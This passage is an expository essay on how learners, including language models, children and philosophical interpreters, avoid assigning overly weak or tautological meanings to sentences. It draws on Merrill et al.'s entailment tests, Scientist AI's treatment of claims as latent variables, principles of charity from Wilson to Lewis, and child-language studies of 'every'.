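This reasoning can apply even to language models, which learn mostly from text and can't observe a speaker's circumstances directly. Texts usually contain more than one sentence, and the first can provide evidence about the circumstances in which the speaker chose the second. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen use this evidence to recover entailments, starting with the uniformly truthful speaker.

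If the speaker can always stop instead of saying one of the three weather sentences, then in hard rain they can truthfully say "it is raining hard", say "it is raining" or stop, each with a probability of 1/3. In light rain, only the last two are available, each with a probability of 1/2. A text that begins "It is raining hard. It is raining." therefore has a probability of 0.1 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.011, the same as one that begins "It is raining hard. It is raining hard." A text that begins "It is raining. It is raining hard." also has a probability of 0.011, but one that begins "It is raining. It is raining." has a probability of 0.061.

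Their first theorem generalises this. For a uniformly truthful speaker, *x* entails *y* if and only if

*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*),

where *p*(*xy*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* and then *y*. The speaker can repeat *x* wherever *x* is true, but can follow it with *y* only where *y* is true too. The two probabilities are equal only if no situation makes *x* true and *y* false.

If every sentence were a tautology, each would entail all the others, and people would say "It is raining. It is not raining." as often as they repeat either sentence. They never do, so the text alone is enough to rule out the tautological reading if the speaker model is right. This test can't show what the sentences are about, because replacing rain with snow throughout would leave all the entailments unchanged.

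People don't choose at random among truths, so the second theorem uses a speaker named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to. The probability that a *Gricean* speaker produces a text *z* in situation *w* is proportional to

exp(α × information(*z*; *w*) − cost(*z*)),

where α represents how much the speaker cares about informing the listener, and longer texts cost more. For such speakers, *x* entails *y* if and only if

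*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x* and stop) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y* and stop).

If *x* entails *y*, someone who has already said *x* adds no information by saying *y*. They are less likely to say *y* than to stop only because saying it takes effort. Repeating *y* also adds no information and takes the same effort, so the two ratios are equal.

The theorem concerns exact probabilities, and estimating them by counting takes a great deal of text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that for sentences of four words it would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and that for sentences of ten words it would take ten million times as much. They also tried the test on artificial text from simulated Gricean speakers in a world with three possible states and seven utterances. A simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two was better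 than raw counts at telling entailed pairs from the others.

Two years later Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real language models, including several versions of Llama, and to standard collections of sentence pairs. It detected entailment well above chance, and generally did better with better models, but the pattern was the opposite of what the theory predicted. The theory predicts that people will tend not to add a sentence that follows from what they have just said, but the models gave such sentences higher scores than others. Only some constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or", fitted the original prediction better.

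To find out why, they looked for sentences that followed from the five before them. After checking the examples by hand, they found that such sentences made up 0.24% of those tested from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from a collection of news stories. They estimated that a Gricean speaker would produce one at most a few times in 100,000. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, as when a reviewer complained of a lemon in a beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, as when a writer ended a long complaint about oysters by expressing disappointment in them.

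The result was still reversed when Merrill and colleagues adapted the test to allow for people repeating themselves in case the listener missed something. They think people may instead state conclusions after giving reasons because the reasons make the conclusions easier to take in, though they have no full account of when this happens. Errors in the models' probabilities could also explain the result. Whatever the cause, a learner that relied on the original speaker model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about most kinds of sentence, even though the text contained the information it needed.

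### Learning values from helpful speakers

Sumers and colleagues apply the rational speech act framework to value learning. Their speaker, a mushroom guide, tries to increase the rewards of a tourist instead of making the tourist's beliefs more accurate. The *horizon* *H* is the number of mushroom patches in which the tourist will use the advice, starting with the one in view. The value of an utterance to the speaker is

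(1/*H*) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/*H*) × average reward in future patches.

An instruction such as "pick the spotted red mushroom" works best for a single patch, but it is useless in a patch without one, while a description of what spots are worth applies in every patch.

Unlike a truth-maximising rule, this approach can learn from instructions as well as descriptions. The pragmatic listener infers which values would have led a helpful guide to give this instruction here. It can also learn from the guide's choice to instruct rather than describe, since an instruction suggests that the guide is thinking only about this patch.

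99 participants wrote 2,772 pieces of advice for tourists with horizons of one, two or four patches. They favoured instructions when the horizon was one and descriptions when it was longer, as the model predicts. The researchers then measured the average reward that different listeners would earn in future patches, where perfect choices would earn 1.75. A literal listener earned 0.79, and listeners that assumed the same horizon for everybody earned 0.83 and 0.91. A pragmatic listener that knew the horizon earned 0.93, and one that had to infer it earned 0.94. The small advantage from inferring the horizon is statistically significant, which is a little surprising because the researchers had set the true horizon themselves. They take it as a sign that the participants didn't follow the theory exactly.

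The advice also helped listeners that went on to learn by trial and error. Over 25 choices, a learner without advice scored 12.14 points below the best possible total, while one that received advice and knew the horizon scored 9.42 points below it.

The participants were also more truthful than the model predicted. A speaker who cares only about the tourist's rewards should sometimes exaggerate, for instance by saying that spots worth +1 are worth +2. The participants regularly chose the true description, even when the false one would have earned the tourist more. Sumers and colleagues conclude that a listener could safely draw stronger inferences by assuming that speakers also care about truth. Truthfulness then helps as one part of the speaker model, alongside the speaker's other reasons for choosing a sentence. However, their listener infers only the guide's values. If it also had to learn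 what the words mean, mistakes in the speaker model could affect both the inferred values and the learned meanings.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building this distinction into the training data of Scientist AI, a proposed system meant to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which introduced the design, observes that we see what people say but not whether it is true. It therefore proposes treating the truth of a statement as a *latent variable*, a hidden cause that the system infers from observed data. It also separates the probability of an event from the probability of the words that describe it. "It is raining" and "precipitation is occurring" are equally likely to be true, but people say the first far more often.

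In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) specify that direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. Almost everything else enters as a *communication act*, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. The record "the speaker said that it is raining" is true even if it is not raining. For each such record, the system must include the claim itself, here "it is raining", among the hidden variables that might explain the record, and estimate the claim's probability. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model that took text at face value would come to repeat the claim, whereas Scientist AI should mainly learn more about the people who make it.

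Asking why a sentence was said is the Bayesian approach, since the evidence is that someone said it. A real fact can explain why many people say the same thing, while a hidden variable that is true in every situation would explain nothing about who says what. Suppose two people report the weather, each independently wrong 5% of the time. A learner that never sees the weather and predicts each report separately needs 1.81 bits a day to encode the reports. If it assumes a hidden fact that both speakers respond to, it needs only 1.35 bits, because the speakers usually agree.

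In the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI also uses uncertainty about meaning when it checks whether another system's plan breaks a safety rule. It considers all the plausible interpretations of the rule and blocks the plan if any of them makes a violation likely enough. A tautological interpretation, on which nothing could break the rule, therefore can't approve a plan by itself. It would do harm only if the update rule had already eliminated the sensible interpretations, as a truth-maximising one would.

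The design still has to establish what its hidden variables mean. Bengio and colleagues say that wording alone can't determine a variable's meaning, which has to come from the wider pattern of evidence. They specify what converting text into records must achieve but don't yet have a finished algorithm for it. They also assume that hidden facts will generally explain people's statements better than other hidden causes would, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

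The assumption could fail if the two weather reporters look through the same dirty window. They will then make the same mistakes, and the hidden variable that best explains their agreement will be how the street looks through the glass. Written sources often copy one another, so a variable that the system labels "X is true" might track what a community believes. Measurements can correct this by showing when the community is wrong, but only on subjects that somebody can measure.

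## Charity in the philosophy of interpretation

Philosophers proposed truth-maximising rules decades before AI researchers did. In 1959 Neil Wilson asked how a name comes to refer to one person rather than another, and imagined someone called Charles who uses the name "Caesar" in five sentences. *Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas, 2023) lists them: Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar), and was married to Boudica. We understand the rest of Charles's vocabulary but know no Roman history. Wilson's rule, which he called the principle of charity, is to examine every individual in the universe and choose the one who makes the largest number of these sentences true. Julius Caesar makes four of them true and Boudica's husband makes one true, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and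 is wrong about the marriage.

Wilson's version of charity rules out the tautological reading because it lets the interpreter choose only whom the name refers to. "Conquered Gaul" keeps its ordinary meaning, and no one conquered Gaul in every possible situation. But the tautological reading becomes possible again if the interpreter has to work out the other words by the same rule. If "was married to" meant "was not the same person as", all five of Charles's statements about Caesar would be true, including that he was married to Boadicea.

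Jackman's *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (2003) extends Wilson's rule to every word in a language and considers a case in which it seems to go wrong. A pedestrian regularly mistakes drips from air conditioners for rain. Counting true statements would favour a reading on which "rain" includes the drips, which is slightly too weak. Jackman replies that the rule should weigh all of a speaker's commitments together instead of counting them. One commitment outweighs another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of them is false. A pedestrian who looks up, sees the machine and says "oh, it isn't raining after all" gives up the claim that it is raining and keeps the belief that such drips are not rain, so the belief outweighs the claim. A learning rule could implement this by giving little or no weight to statements that people later take back.

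### What people reject

Willard Van Orman Quine based a theory of translation on what people accept and reject. He imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any known one, with no interpreter. The linguist starts with sentences that people accept in some circumstances and not in others. The *stimulus meaning* of a sentence is a speaker's dispositions to assent to it or dissent from it under different sensory stimulation. People assent to "it is raining" when they see rain and dissent from it when they see a dry street, but they assent to "2+2=4" whatever they see. A linguist who matches stimulus meanings will therefore not translate one of these sentences as the other.

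Quine's principle of charity is a separate check on translations, but it wouldn't have been enough to rule out tautological readings. Under this principle, a translation that makes people sound very silly is probably bad. Quine added that for translation theory "banal messages are the breath of life", and few messages are more banal than 2+2=4. A later version, "Save the obvious", which Jackman quotes, is to translate sentences that everybody accepts without hesitation as sentences that are true and preferably obvious too. Some sentences, such as "1+1=2", are always obvious, and others, such as "It is raining", are obvious only in the right weather. Quine observes that if people won't assent to a sentence in the rain, we have reason not to translate it as "It is raining". By the same reasoning, if they reject a sentence on a dry day, we have reason not to translate it as a truth of arithmetic.

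Suppose the learner asks the weather speaker about both sentences every day for 100 days, and the speaker says yes to one and no to the other, with the usual 5% of mistakes. The intended reading makes 190 of the 200 answers correct. The tautological reading makes every yes correct and every no a mistake, so it scores 100 out of 200. This calculation assumes nothing about the word "not". It drops the premise that only assertions count towards the score, and so includes the "no" answers that a learner never gets from assertions alone.

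The change works just as well under the soft rule if the learner uses 1 minus its credence for each sentence the speaker rejects. The tautological reading then drops to zero the first time the speaker says no. A reading that gives every sentence a meaning with a credence of 0.99 is not eliminated, but it loses 6.6 bits for each no, or about 3.3 bits per answer if half the answers are no. The intended reading loses only 0.152 bits per answer if the learner is 90% sure of the weather. Even if the near-certain reading started 100 bits ahead, it would be behind after 32 answers.

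This is probably the easiest to build of the remedies philosophers have proposed. A machine can ask yes-or-no questions and record when people correct it. It can also choose questions whose answers depend on which of the remaining readings is correct. For instance, it can ask "is it raining?" on a dry, overcast day, and a no would count against the meaning "it is raining or overcast".

### Keeping "not" fixed

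Donald Davidson turned charity into a method for interpreting a whole language from scratch. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson's evidence consists of which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. This evidence supports a theory with a finite number of axioms about words and ways of combining them. For every sentence of the language, the theory entails a statement of when that sentence is true, such as "'Es regnet' is true if and only if it is raining".

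The interpreter seems to face a circle, which Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. We can't work out what a sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, or what the speaker believes without knowing what the sentence means. Davidson's solution is to use the fact that we can often tell that someone holds a sentence true before we know what it means. We then assume that the speaker is mostly right and work out the meaning from there. Without further constraints, this method leads to the tautological reading. As Al-Khalfa (2025) points out in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, a principle that maximised truth could give the speaker only true beliefs.

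Davidson has further constraints. The interpreter looks at how acceptance of a sentence varies with the circumstances, and must build the meanings of sentences from the meanings of words. In the weather example, the two sentences differ only in the word "not". If "not" means negation, "it is not raining" is true exactly when "it is raining" is false. So if "it is raining" means that 2+2=4, "it is not raining" is a contradiction. The 32 reports of rain are then true and the 68 reports of dry weather are false, for a score of 32 out of 100. The intended reading scores 95. The table gives the scores for all five candidates when "not" means negation.

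| "It is raining" means | True reports of rain (of 32) | True reports of dry weather (of 68) | All (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining hard | 9.5 | 67.5 | 77 |
| It is raining | 28.5 | 66.5 | 95 |
| It is raining or overcast | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Something exists | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 2+2=4 | 32 | 0 | 32 |

Without this constraint, the score rose steadily as the meaning of "it is raining" got weaker. Now it peaks at the intended meaning, because weakening a sentence strengthens its negation. Including another kind of weather in the meaning of "it is raining" raises the score only if, in that weather, the speaker says "it is raining" more often than "it is not raining". The speaker does this in light rain but not under dry, grey skies.

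### What entitles the interpreter to fix "not"

The requirement that sentence meanings depend on word meanings doesn't determine what "not" means. An interpreter could read "not" as turning any proposition into the set of all situations, and "raining" as always yielding a truth. This reading would have a finite dictionary and a rule for every combination, and it would make all 100 reports true. The interpreter therefore needs a reason to read "not" as negation before applying the truth score to everything else.

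Davidson's reason is that we can't understand people unless we take them to share our basic logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence, which concerns whether a speaker's beliefs fit together logically, and a principle of correspondence, which concerns whether they fit the world. But the tautological reading violates neither principle if the learner considers only assertions. Truths of arithmetic are consistent with one another, so the speaker seems perfectly logical.

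Quine instead proposes that an expression means "not" if adding it to a sentence always turns assent into dissent and vice versa. On his test, an expression means "and" if people accept the sentences it forms when they accept both parts, and reject them when they reject either part. The weather speaker says yes to "it is not raining" whenever they say no to "it is raining", so a learner could identify "not" from the 200 answers without checking the weather.

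This is a good answer, but the test requires the learner to recognise a yes and a no. If the learner could also choose the meaning of "no" by maximising truth, it could treat "no" as a polite noise, ignore the 100 rejections and return to the tautological reading. It could also swap yes and no, so that "it is raining" means that it is dry and 190 of the 200 answers are still correct. Unprompted statements help, since people usually volunteer sentences they accept. Davidson's interpreter similarly assumes that utterances are mostly sincere. Siantonas adds clues for checking this assumption. If listeners laugh, the speaker may have been joking, and if a speaker responds to hostility by repeating the sentence just as aggressively, they probably mean it.

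So the interpreter is justified in fixing the meaning of "not" once something outside the truth score identifies acceptance and rejection. A simple way to do this for a machine would be to give users two buttons, "right" and "wrong", and program what each button means into the learning rule. The learner could then work out what "not" means and keep that meaning the same in every sentence.

Human translators keep the usual meaning of "not" even when that makes an author sound illogical. *A New Approach to Charity* reports an example from the philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is here and not here at the same moment. A more charitable translator could look for other meanings in Hegel's words. Thagard and Nisbett object that Hegel used the German for "and" and "not" in such familiar ways that no other translation would be appropriate.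 The ordinary uses of these words settle what they mean, even in the sentence that sounds strange.

### Readings about the speaker's own beliefs

Once the meaning of "not" is fixed, the tautological reading no longer scores highest, but neither does the intended one. The padded reading "it is raining or the speaker is mistaken about whether it is" scores 98.5. Its negation is true only on dry days when the speaker is right, so all 32 reports of rain are true on this reading, as are 66.5 of the 68 reports of dry weather. The reading "I believe that it is raining" scores 100, because the speaker's mistakes are honest and every report is therefore a true statement about what the speaker believes.

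Yes-or-no questions don't show whether a sentence means "it is raining" or "I believe that it is raining", since people answer according to their beliefs either way. Longer sentences are more useful. "I thought it was raining, but it wasn't" makes sense, whereas "I thought I believed that it was raining, but I didn't believe it" does not. Arguments are also evidence. In an example from Siantonas, someone far from a window mistakes the condensation running down it for rain and says "Es regnet". Kurt, who is right beside the window, disagrees. If each were only describing their own beliefs, they would have nothing to argue about.

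But such sentences may be too rare to change the result. Suppose the weather speaker discovers all five mistakes and corrects each one by saying "I was wrong about the rain". The corrections are true on the intended reading, which makes 100 of the 105 statements true. They are false on the belief reading, because the speaker did believe what they said, so that reading also makes 100 of the 105 true. Jackman's weighting breaks the tie. If the learner drops the five withdrawn reports, the intended reading makes all 100 remaining statements true and the belief reading makes only 95 true. The learner still depends on the speaker discovering most of their mistakes, which is more likely for rain than for many other subjects.

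### Mistakes that make sense

Truth-maximising interpreters also have trouble with mistakes that whole communities share. Davidson suggested that nobody has ever really believed that the earth is flat, because people so wrong about the earth may not have been thinking of it at all. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against several people who did believe it, including Democritus, and that the belief was not unreasonable before there was good evidence against it. In the rain dance example from *A New Approach to Charity*, an observer may have good evidence both that people dance to bring rain and that rain seldom follows. An interpreter determined to make the dancers right would have to conclude that they were talking about something else.

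Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five strengths of charity, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational. They accept only the three weakest, the strongest of which is to judge people irrational only with an empirically justified account of what they are doing. That condition is easy to adapt to false statements. A learner could attribute a mistake whenever it had a good explanation for why the speaker made it, such as a dirty window, and count such mistakes only lightly against a reading.

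Under Richard Grandy's *principle of humanity* (1973), we interpret others as believing and saying what we would believe and say in their place. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man Paul is looking at has a martini but isn't a philosopher. Another man, out of sight in the garden, has a martini and is a philosopher. Under a truth-maximising rule, we would take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, but in Paul's place we wouldn't have known about him.

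The principle of humanity rules out the tautological reading only because it covers what we would say as well as what we would believe. If we were standing at a wet window, we would believe that it was raining and that 2+2=4, but we would have no reason to say the latter. A machine could apply the principle by predicting what a person would say in the speaker's situation, which requires the kind of speaker model that likelihood-based rules use.

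### Knowledge instead of truth

In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, Timothy Williamson (2004) defends the view that the nature of reference is to maximise knowledge, rather than truth. One of his objections to Davidson's principle is that it rates highly an interpretation on which Stone Age people assent to many truths of quantum mechanics, if that happens to fit the structure of their language. Maximising knowledge would not favour this interpretation on the basis of those assents, because Stone Age people had no way of knowing those truths.

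McGlynn (2012) discusses another of Williamson's examples in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*. Emanuel thinks he can read people's lives in their faces. Looking at a stranger called Celia, he says "she is standing in front of me" and then describes her character and history in detail. The description is entirely wrong about Celia but happens to fit Elsie, whom he has never heard of. Maximising truth implies that "she" refers to Elsie. Maximising knowledge favours Celia, because Emanuel knows that Celia is standing in front of him and knows nothing about Elsie.

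Arithmetic is a harder test than quantum mechanics, because the weather speaker does know that 2+2=4. A common account of knowledge includes a safety condition: a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Belief in any necessary truth meets this condition, even if someone merely guesses that 78 + 96 = 174. McGlynn therefore prefers a stricter condition, which also requires the truth of similar beliefs that the person might easily have formed in a similar way. The guess fails this condition because the person might easily have guessed 173. But the stricter condition doesn't rule out the tautological reading. The weather speaker might easily have said "it is not raining" instead, and that statement would also have been true on the tautological reading.

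Williamson's answer to another version of the Emanuel case does rule out the tautological reading. Suppose Emanuel knows Elsie well, and everything he says while looking at Celia is something he knows about Elsie. Williamson says Emanuel still expresses false beliefs about Celia, because his judgements are not causally based on his knowledge of Elsie. Likewise, the weather speaker's reports are based on looking through the window, not on knowledge of arithmetic. A machine could test this by having someone draw the curtains. A person stating truths of arithmetic would carry on as before, while the weather speaker would have to guess or stop.

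McGlynn argues that these causal connections are enough to settle what a speaker means, even without knowledge. In one example, Jane is testing a hallucinogenic drug and sees several people in her cubicle, of whom only Helen is real. Jane looks at Helen and says "she is freckled", which is true. She doesn't know it, because she is aware that she is hallucinating and might easily have picked one of the imaginary people. Yet she is clearly talking about Helen. The weather example can show the same thing. If the window were so dirty that the speaker was right only 60% of the time, the reports would hardly count as knowledge, but "it is raining" would still mean that it is raining.

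This objection seems right, and it makes the learner's task easier. A machine needs no theory of knowledge to measure whether reports depend on the weather, and a likelihood-based rule already measures this. Knowledge maximisation still offers the useful restriction that a reading should get no credit for truths the speaker was in no position to find out.

### Two ways of counting knowledge

A rule that maximises knowledge must also specify what it counts. Al-Khalfa tests two versions on a case adapted from Saul Kripke. A speaker meets a butcher called Jones at the market. The next day the speaker sees Smith raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and says "Jones is raking leaves". "Jones" still refers to the butcher, so the statement is false unless the butcher is also raking leaves.

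Al-Khalfa first counts the sentences that express something the speaker knows. Of eight sentences the speaker accepts, four do so if "Jones" refers to the butcher, and six do if it refers to Smith. Smith is the wrong answer but gets the higher count because of trivial truths. The speaker accepts "Jones is Jones", "this guy is this guy", "Jones is this guy" and "this guy is Jones", and if "Jones" and "this guy" both refer to Smith, all four mean that Smith is Smith. The tautological reading of the weather reports benefits in the same way, because 2+2=4 can be counted a hundred times.

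The alternative is to count distinct pieces of knowledge, so that repeating a truism adds nothing. The butcher now wins by four to two. In the weather example, the reports express one piece of knowledge on the tautological reading and up to 95 on the intended one, if each day's weather counts separately. But a learner that hasn't fixed the meaning of "not" can still get 100 distinct pieces of knowledge by taking the report on day *n* to mean that there are more than *n* grains of sand on Earth.

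Al-Khalfa finds another problem, which applies even to two competing readings of a single name. Suppose the speaker also calls the butcher "that guy", in sentences that already express everything the speaker knows about him. Reading "Jones" as Smith then loses no knowledge, and in a larger version of the example the two readings tie at seven each. The same problem affects weather reports. If the speaker also says "rain is falling" on the same days, that sentence expresses all their knowledge of the rain, so "it is raining" can be read as something else without loss. Reading it as 2+2=4 would even add a piece of knowledge.

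Pooling many speakers doesn't remove the difficulty. Al-Khalfa imagines 100 speakers, each with ten pieces of knowledge about the right person. Thirty of them confuse him with someone else, and each of the thirty learns 100 things about that other person in a day. If the rule counts sentences, the wrong reference gains 3,000 points from the confused minority and loses only about 1,000 from all the speakers together. A company that learned meanings from all its users' messages could make the same mistake if a few talkative users were confused.

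A speaker's usage can also diverge from their community's. In *Interpretive Charity and Content Externalism*, a mathematician called Alfred uses "polygon" for any closed figure with straight sides, while the people around him gradually restrict it to figures with five or more. We would eventually say that Alfred is wrong to call triangles polygons. An interpretive rule that maximises his knowledge, or the truth of what he says, would still give his word the older, wider meaning. This matters more for a machine that has to apply a rule written in the public language than for one that has to work out what Alfred has in mind.

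### Lewis on natural meanings and trust

Some readings fit everything people accept and reject, and still seem wrong. Kurt's "Es regnet" could be read as "it is raining and this hour will last 60 minutes", which is true whenever it is raining. David Lewis's preference for natural meanings, which counted against gerrymandered readings of "London", counts against this one too. Lewis also applies it to whole grammars, preferring "straight" ones, which a linguist might propose, to "bent" ones, which might add that any expression containing "cabbage" more than forty times means that God is great. He warns that it is circular for a philosopher to explain meaning by straightness and then explain straightness as what is easy to say in our language. An engineer doesn't have this problem and can give the learner a list of ordinary concepts to prefer. But this preference doesn't exclude the tautological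 reading, because its single rule is as straight as any.

Lewis's convention of truthfulness and trust can do more to rule out tautological readings, depending on how we define trust. Lewis admits that if trust only means expecting others to be truthful, both parts of the convention are trivially satisfied for sentences nobody uses. The tautological reading makes them trivially satisfied for used sentences too, since a tautology is always true.

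To deal with unused sentences, Lewis had redefined trust with a likelihood ratio:

P(someone says the sentence | it is true) / P(someone says the sentence | it is false).

For a given sentence, people trust in a language to the extent that they think this ratio exceeds 1. The weather record gives the following values for "it is raining".

| "It is raining" means | Said when true | Said when false | Ratio |
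|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining hard | 95% | 25% | 3.8 |
| It is raining | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| It is raining or overcast | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| 2+2=4 | 32% | never false | undefined |

Lewis's equivalent test compares how likely people are to say the sentence when it is true with how likely they are to say it in general. It gives a definite result for the last row, where both probabilities are 32%, so there is no trust. The stronger definition therefore excludes the tautological reading and ranks the intended meaning above the two readings that are slightly too strong or too weak. It doesn't exclude "I believe that it is raining", because the speaker says the sentence only when that reading is true.

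Lewis gave up this definition for unused sentences because it fails for very long ones. If we heard someone utter a sentence of a million words, we would assume that they were trying to win a bet or hold up a debate. Whether the sentence was true would have almost no effect on whether they uttered it, so the ratio would be close to 1. Some short sentences have the same problem. Speaks mentions "the number of trees in Canada is odd", for which we can't imagine anyone having good evidence. Lewis therefore relies on grammar instead, and extends the rules for used sentences to unused ones in the most straightforward way.

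A machine could follow this procedure by estimating the ratios for common sentences from a record of what people said and what was happening at the time, finding a simple dictionary and grammar that account for them, and using these to interpret everything else. It could then interpret a claim that the number of trees in Canada is odd, because people use "number", "tree" and "odd" in many sentences whose truth they can check. The procedure needs enough sentences that are sometimes false and that people say more often when the sentences are true than when they are false.

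## How children avoid meanings that are too weak

Children learn most words by hearing other people use them, and most of what people tell them about everyday things is true. A child who ranked meanings by truth alone would settle on weak ones, yet children grow up knowing that "it is raining" is about rain. So something must steer them away from weak meanings, perhaps correction, negation, a preference for strong meanings or an understanding of why people speak. Researchers have looked for signs of each in recordings of parents and toddlers.

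### The subset problem

Suppose a child thinks that "every" means "some". When a parent truthfully says "every toy is broken", some toy is broken too, so the sentence is also true on the child's reading, and the child has no reason to revise that reading. The opposite mistake is much easier to discover. A child who thinks that "some" means "every" will soon hear "some of your toys are broken" while holding one that works.

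True examples never refute a hypothesis that is too general, a difficulty known as the *subset problem*. Choe and Papafragou (2025) trace it to Quine and describe how it affects nouns, whose meanings often nest, as "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" do. If an adult points at one Labrador after another and calls each a "fep", the word might mean Labradors or dogs in general. Jenkins et al. (2015) point out that no number of Labradors can rule out the broader meaning.

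Linguists first proposed solutions to this problem for grammar, where parents rarely correct children's mistakes. Parents correct false statements more often, and Brown and Hanlon (1970) found that they objected to about a quarter of them. An objection can reveal that a meaning is too weak. For example, a child who thinks "every" means "some" might find one broken toy, say "every toy is broken", and may then be told that this isn't true.

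### Starting from the strongest meaning

In 1994, Stephen Crain and colleagues proposed a solution that is the opposite of truth-maximisation, the *Semantic Subset Principle*. A child who could understand a sentence in several ways starts with the reading that is true in the fewest circumstances. If that reading is too strong, people will eventually say the sentence when the reading is false, and the child can then weaken it.

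According to Foppolo et al. (2014), Crain's team argued that adults, unlike children, have a built-in preference for the weaker reading when one reading of an ambiguous sentence entails the other. This preference amounts to a truth-maximising rule for ambiguities. Foppolo et al. tested adults on sentences such as "The orange parakeet is the only one that is hiding itself", varied how much context they gave, and found that context mattered more than which reading was weaker.

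Moscati and Crain (2014) gave Italian-speaking five-year-olds sentences like "there might not be a cow in the box". The children strongly preferred a reading on which there cannot be a cow, while adults strongly preferred the weak reading, which leaves open whether there is one. This is what the principle predicts, but Dieuleveut, van Dooren and colleagues (2022) point out in *Finding the force* that interpreting such results this way assumes the children already know what the Italian for "can" means. A child who thought it meant "must" would give the same answers, since "there must not be a cow" also excludes one.

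In *Why We Should Abandon the Semantic Subset Principle*, Musolino, Laity d'Agostino and Piantadosi (2019) argue in reply that Moscati and Crain never define their hypothesis clearly, leave out key facts and contradict the theory they are defending, and that better explanations are available. One alternative is that children use the context. Moscati et al. object that context doesn't fully explain how children first understand negative sentences with words like "might", and suggest that young children's grammar at first allows only one interpretation of them. If so, children at that stage don't need a rule for choosing between interpretations.

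The principle would be risky for a machine in any case because it can favour contradictions and lists of days, as a reward for content can. Starting from the strongest meaning makes sense only if someone has already removed those candidates.

### What parents say with "every"

Rasin and Aravind (2020) checked whether children need a special principle to learn that "every" doesn't just mean "some". They used the Manchester corpus, which contains transcripts of 12 British children playing with their mothers over a year, from about age two to three. The adults used "every", or a word containing it such as "everybody", in 746 of 339,713 utterances, and the children in 72 of 224,795. Both researchers independently read each use in context, with up to 50 lines before it and five after, and judged whether it would have been false or odd if "every" meant "some". They assumed that a child might ignore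 about 2% of what it hears as noise, so evidence had to be more common than that to count.

| Evidence against "some" | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| An adult objects to the child's use of "every" | 1 of 72 uses by children |
| "Every" with "not", in a context that rules out "some" | 0 of 77 |
| "Every" with words that don't go with "some", as in "almost every" | 13 of 746 uses by adults |
| A statement would tell the child what both already know | 94 of 528 statements |
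| A question would ask what both already know | 37 of 161 questions |

The children were hardly ever corrected on their use of "every", though they said it so rarely that the sample may be misleading. There is also evidence that children have usually learned the word by the time they start using it, which would leave little to correct.

More surprisingly, "not" was no help, even though negation reverses which of two claims is stronger. A child who thinks "every" means "some" should take "not every toy is broken" to mean "no toy is broken", which is stronger than the adult meaning and false when half the toys are fine. But the child could also take it to mean that some toy is not broken, which is true in the same situations as the adult meaning. The child's mistakes about what "every" means and how it combines with "not" then cancel out. Keeping the meaning of "not" fixed, as Davidson's interpreter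 does, therefore isn't enough unless the learner also knows which part of the sentence "not" applies to.

The useful evidence came from sentences that would have been pointless if "every" had meant "some". If parent and child can both see that some guests have arrived, the parent might sensibly ask "is everyone here?" but would have no reason to ask "is someone here?" Likewise, if both know that the child's brother ate a biscuit, the parent can add something new by saying "he ate every biscuit" but not by saying "he ate some biscuit". Read as "some", 131 of the 746 uses (17.5%) would have broken one of two conversational rules, which are not to tell people what they already know and not to ask questions whose answers are already obvious. Rasin and Aravind conclude that a child who expects speakers to follow these rules can reject "some" as the meaning without any special principle of learning.

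Merrill, Wu and colleagues found that writers sometimes repeat or sum up what they have just said, so a learner shouldn't reject a meaning just because it makes a single remark redundant. But fewer than 2% of the sentences they tested were redundant in this way, whereas nearly 18% of the parents' statements with "every" would be redundant if it meant "some". Parents may well repeat themselves more to toddlers than journalists do to readers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

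Rasin and Aravind left out another kind of evidence, which might have added 26 statements. If a parent has plainly seen that a child ate all the biscuits, it would be odd to say only that the child ate some. To notice this, the child must be able to think of the stronger statement the parent could have made. On one theory, people compare a sentence only with alternatives they have words for, so a child would need a word with a stronger meaning than "some" before using this evidence to learn one. The rational speech act model has a similar problem, because its listener has to know which other sentences the speaker could have chosen and what they mean.

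These counts show what evidence the children had, but the study doesn't test whether they used it. Two adults decided from transcripts what a two-year-old knew, and the argument requires toddlers to apply rules of conversation before they know what "every" means. Still, the result supports asking why a sentence was said, because the parents' reasons for speaking gave plenty of evidence against reading "every" as "some", and the truth of their statements gave almost none.

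### Meanings of "every" that are too strong

Rasin and Aravind also tested a rival meaning that is too strong rather than too weak. It is like the ordinary meaning of "every" but applies only to groups of at least three things. English speakers rarely use "every" for two things, because they can say "both", so this meaning fits nearly all their uses of the word. A clear exception would be a teacher who tells a colleague to send home every pupil with a rash, without knowing how many there are, because the order still makes sense if there turns out to be only one.

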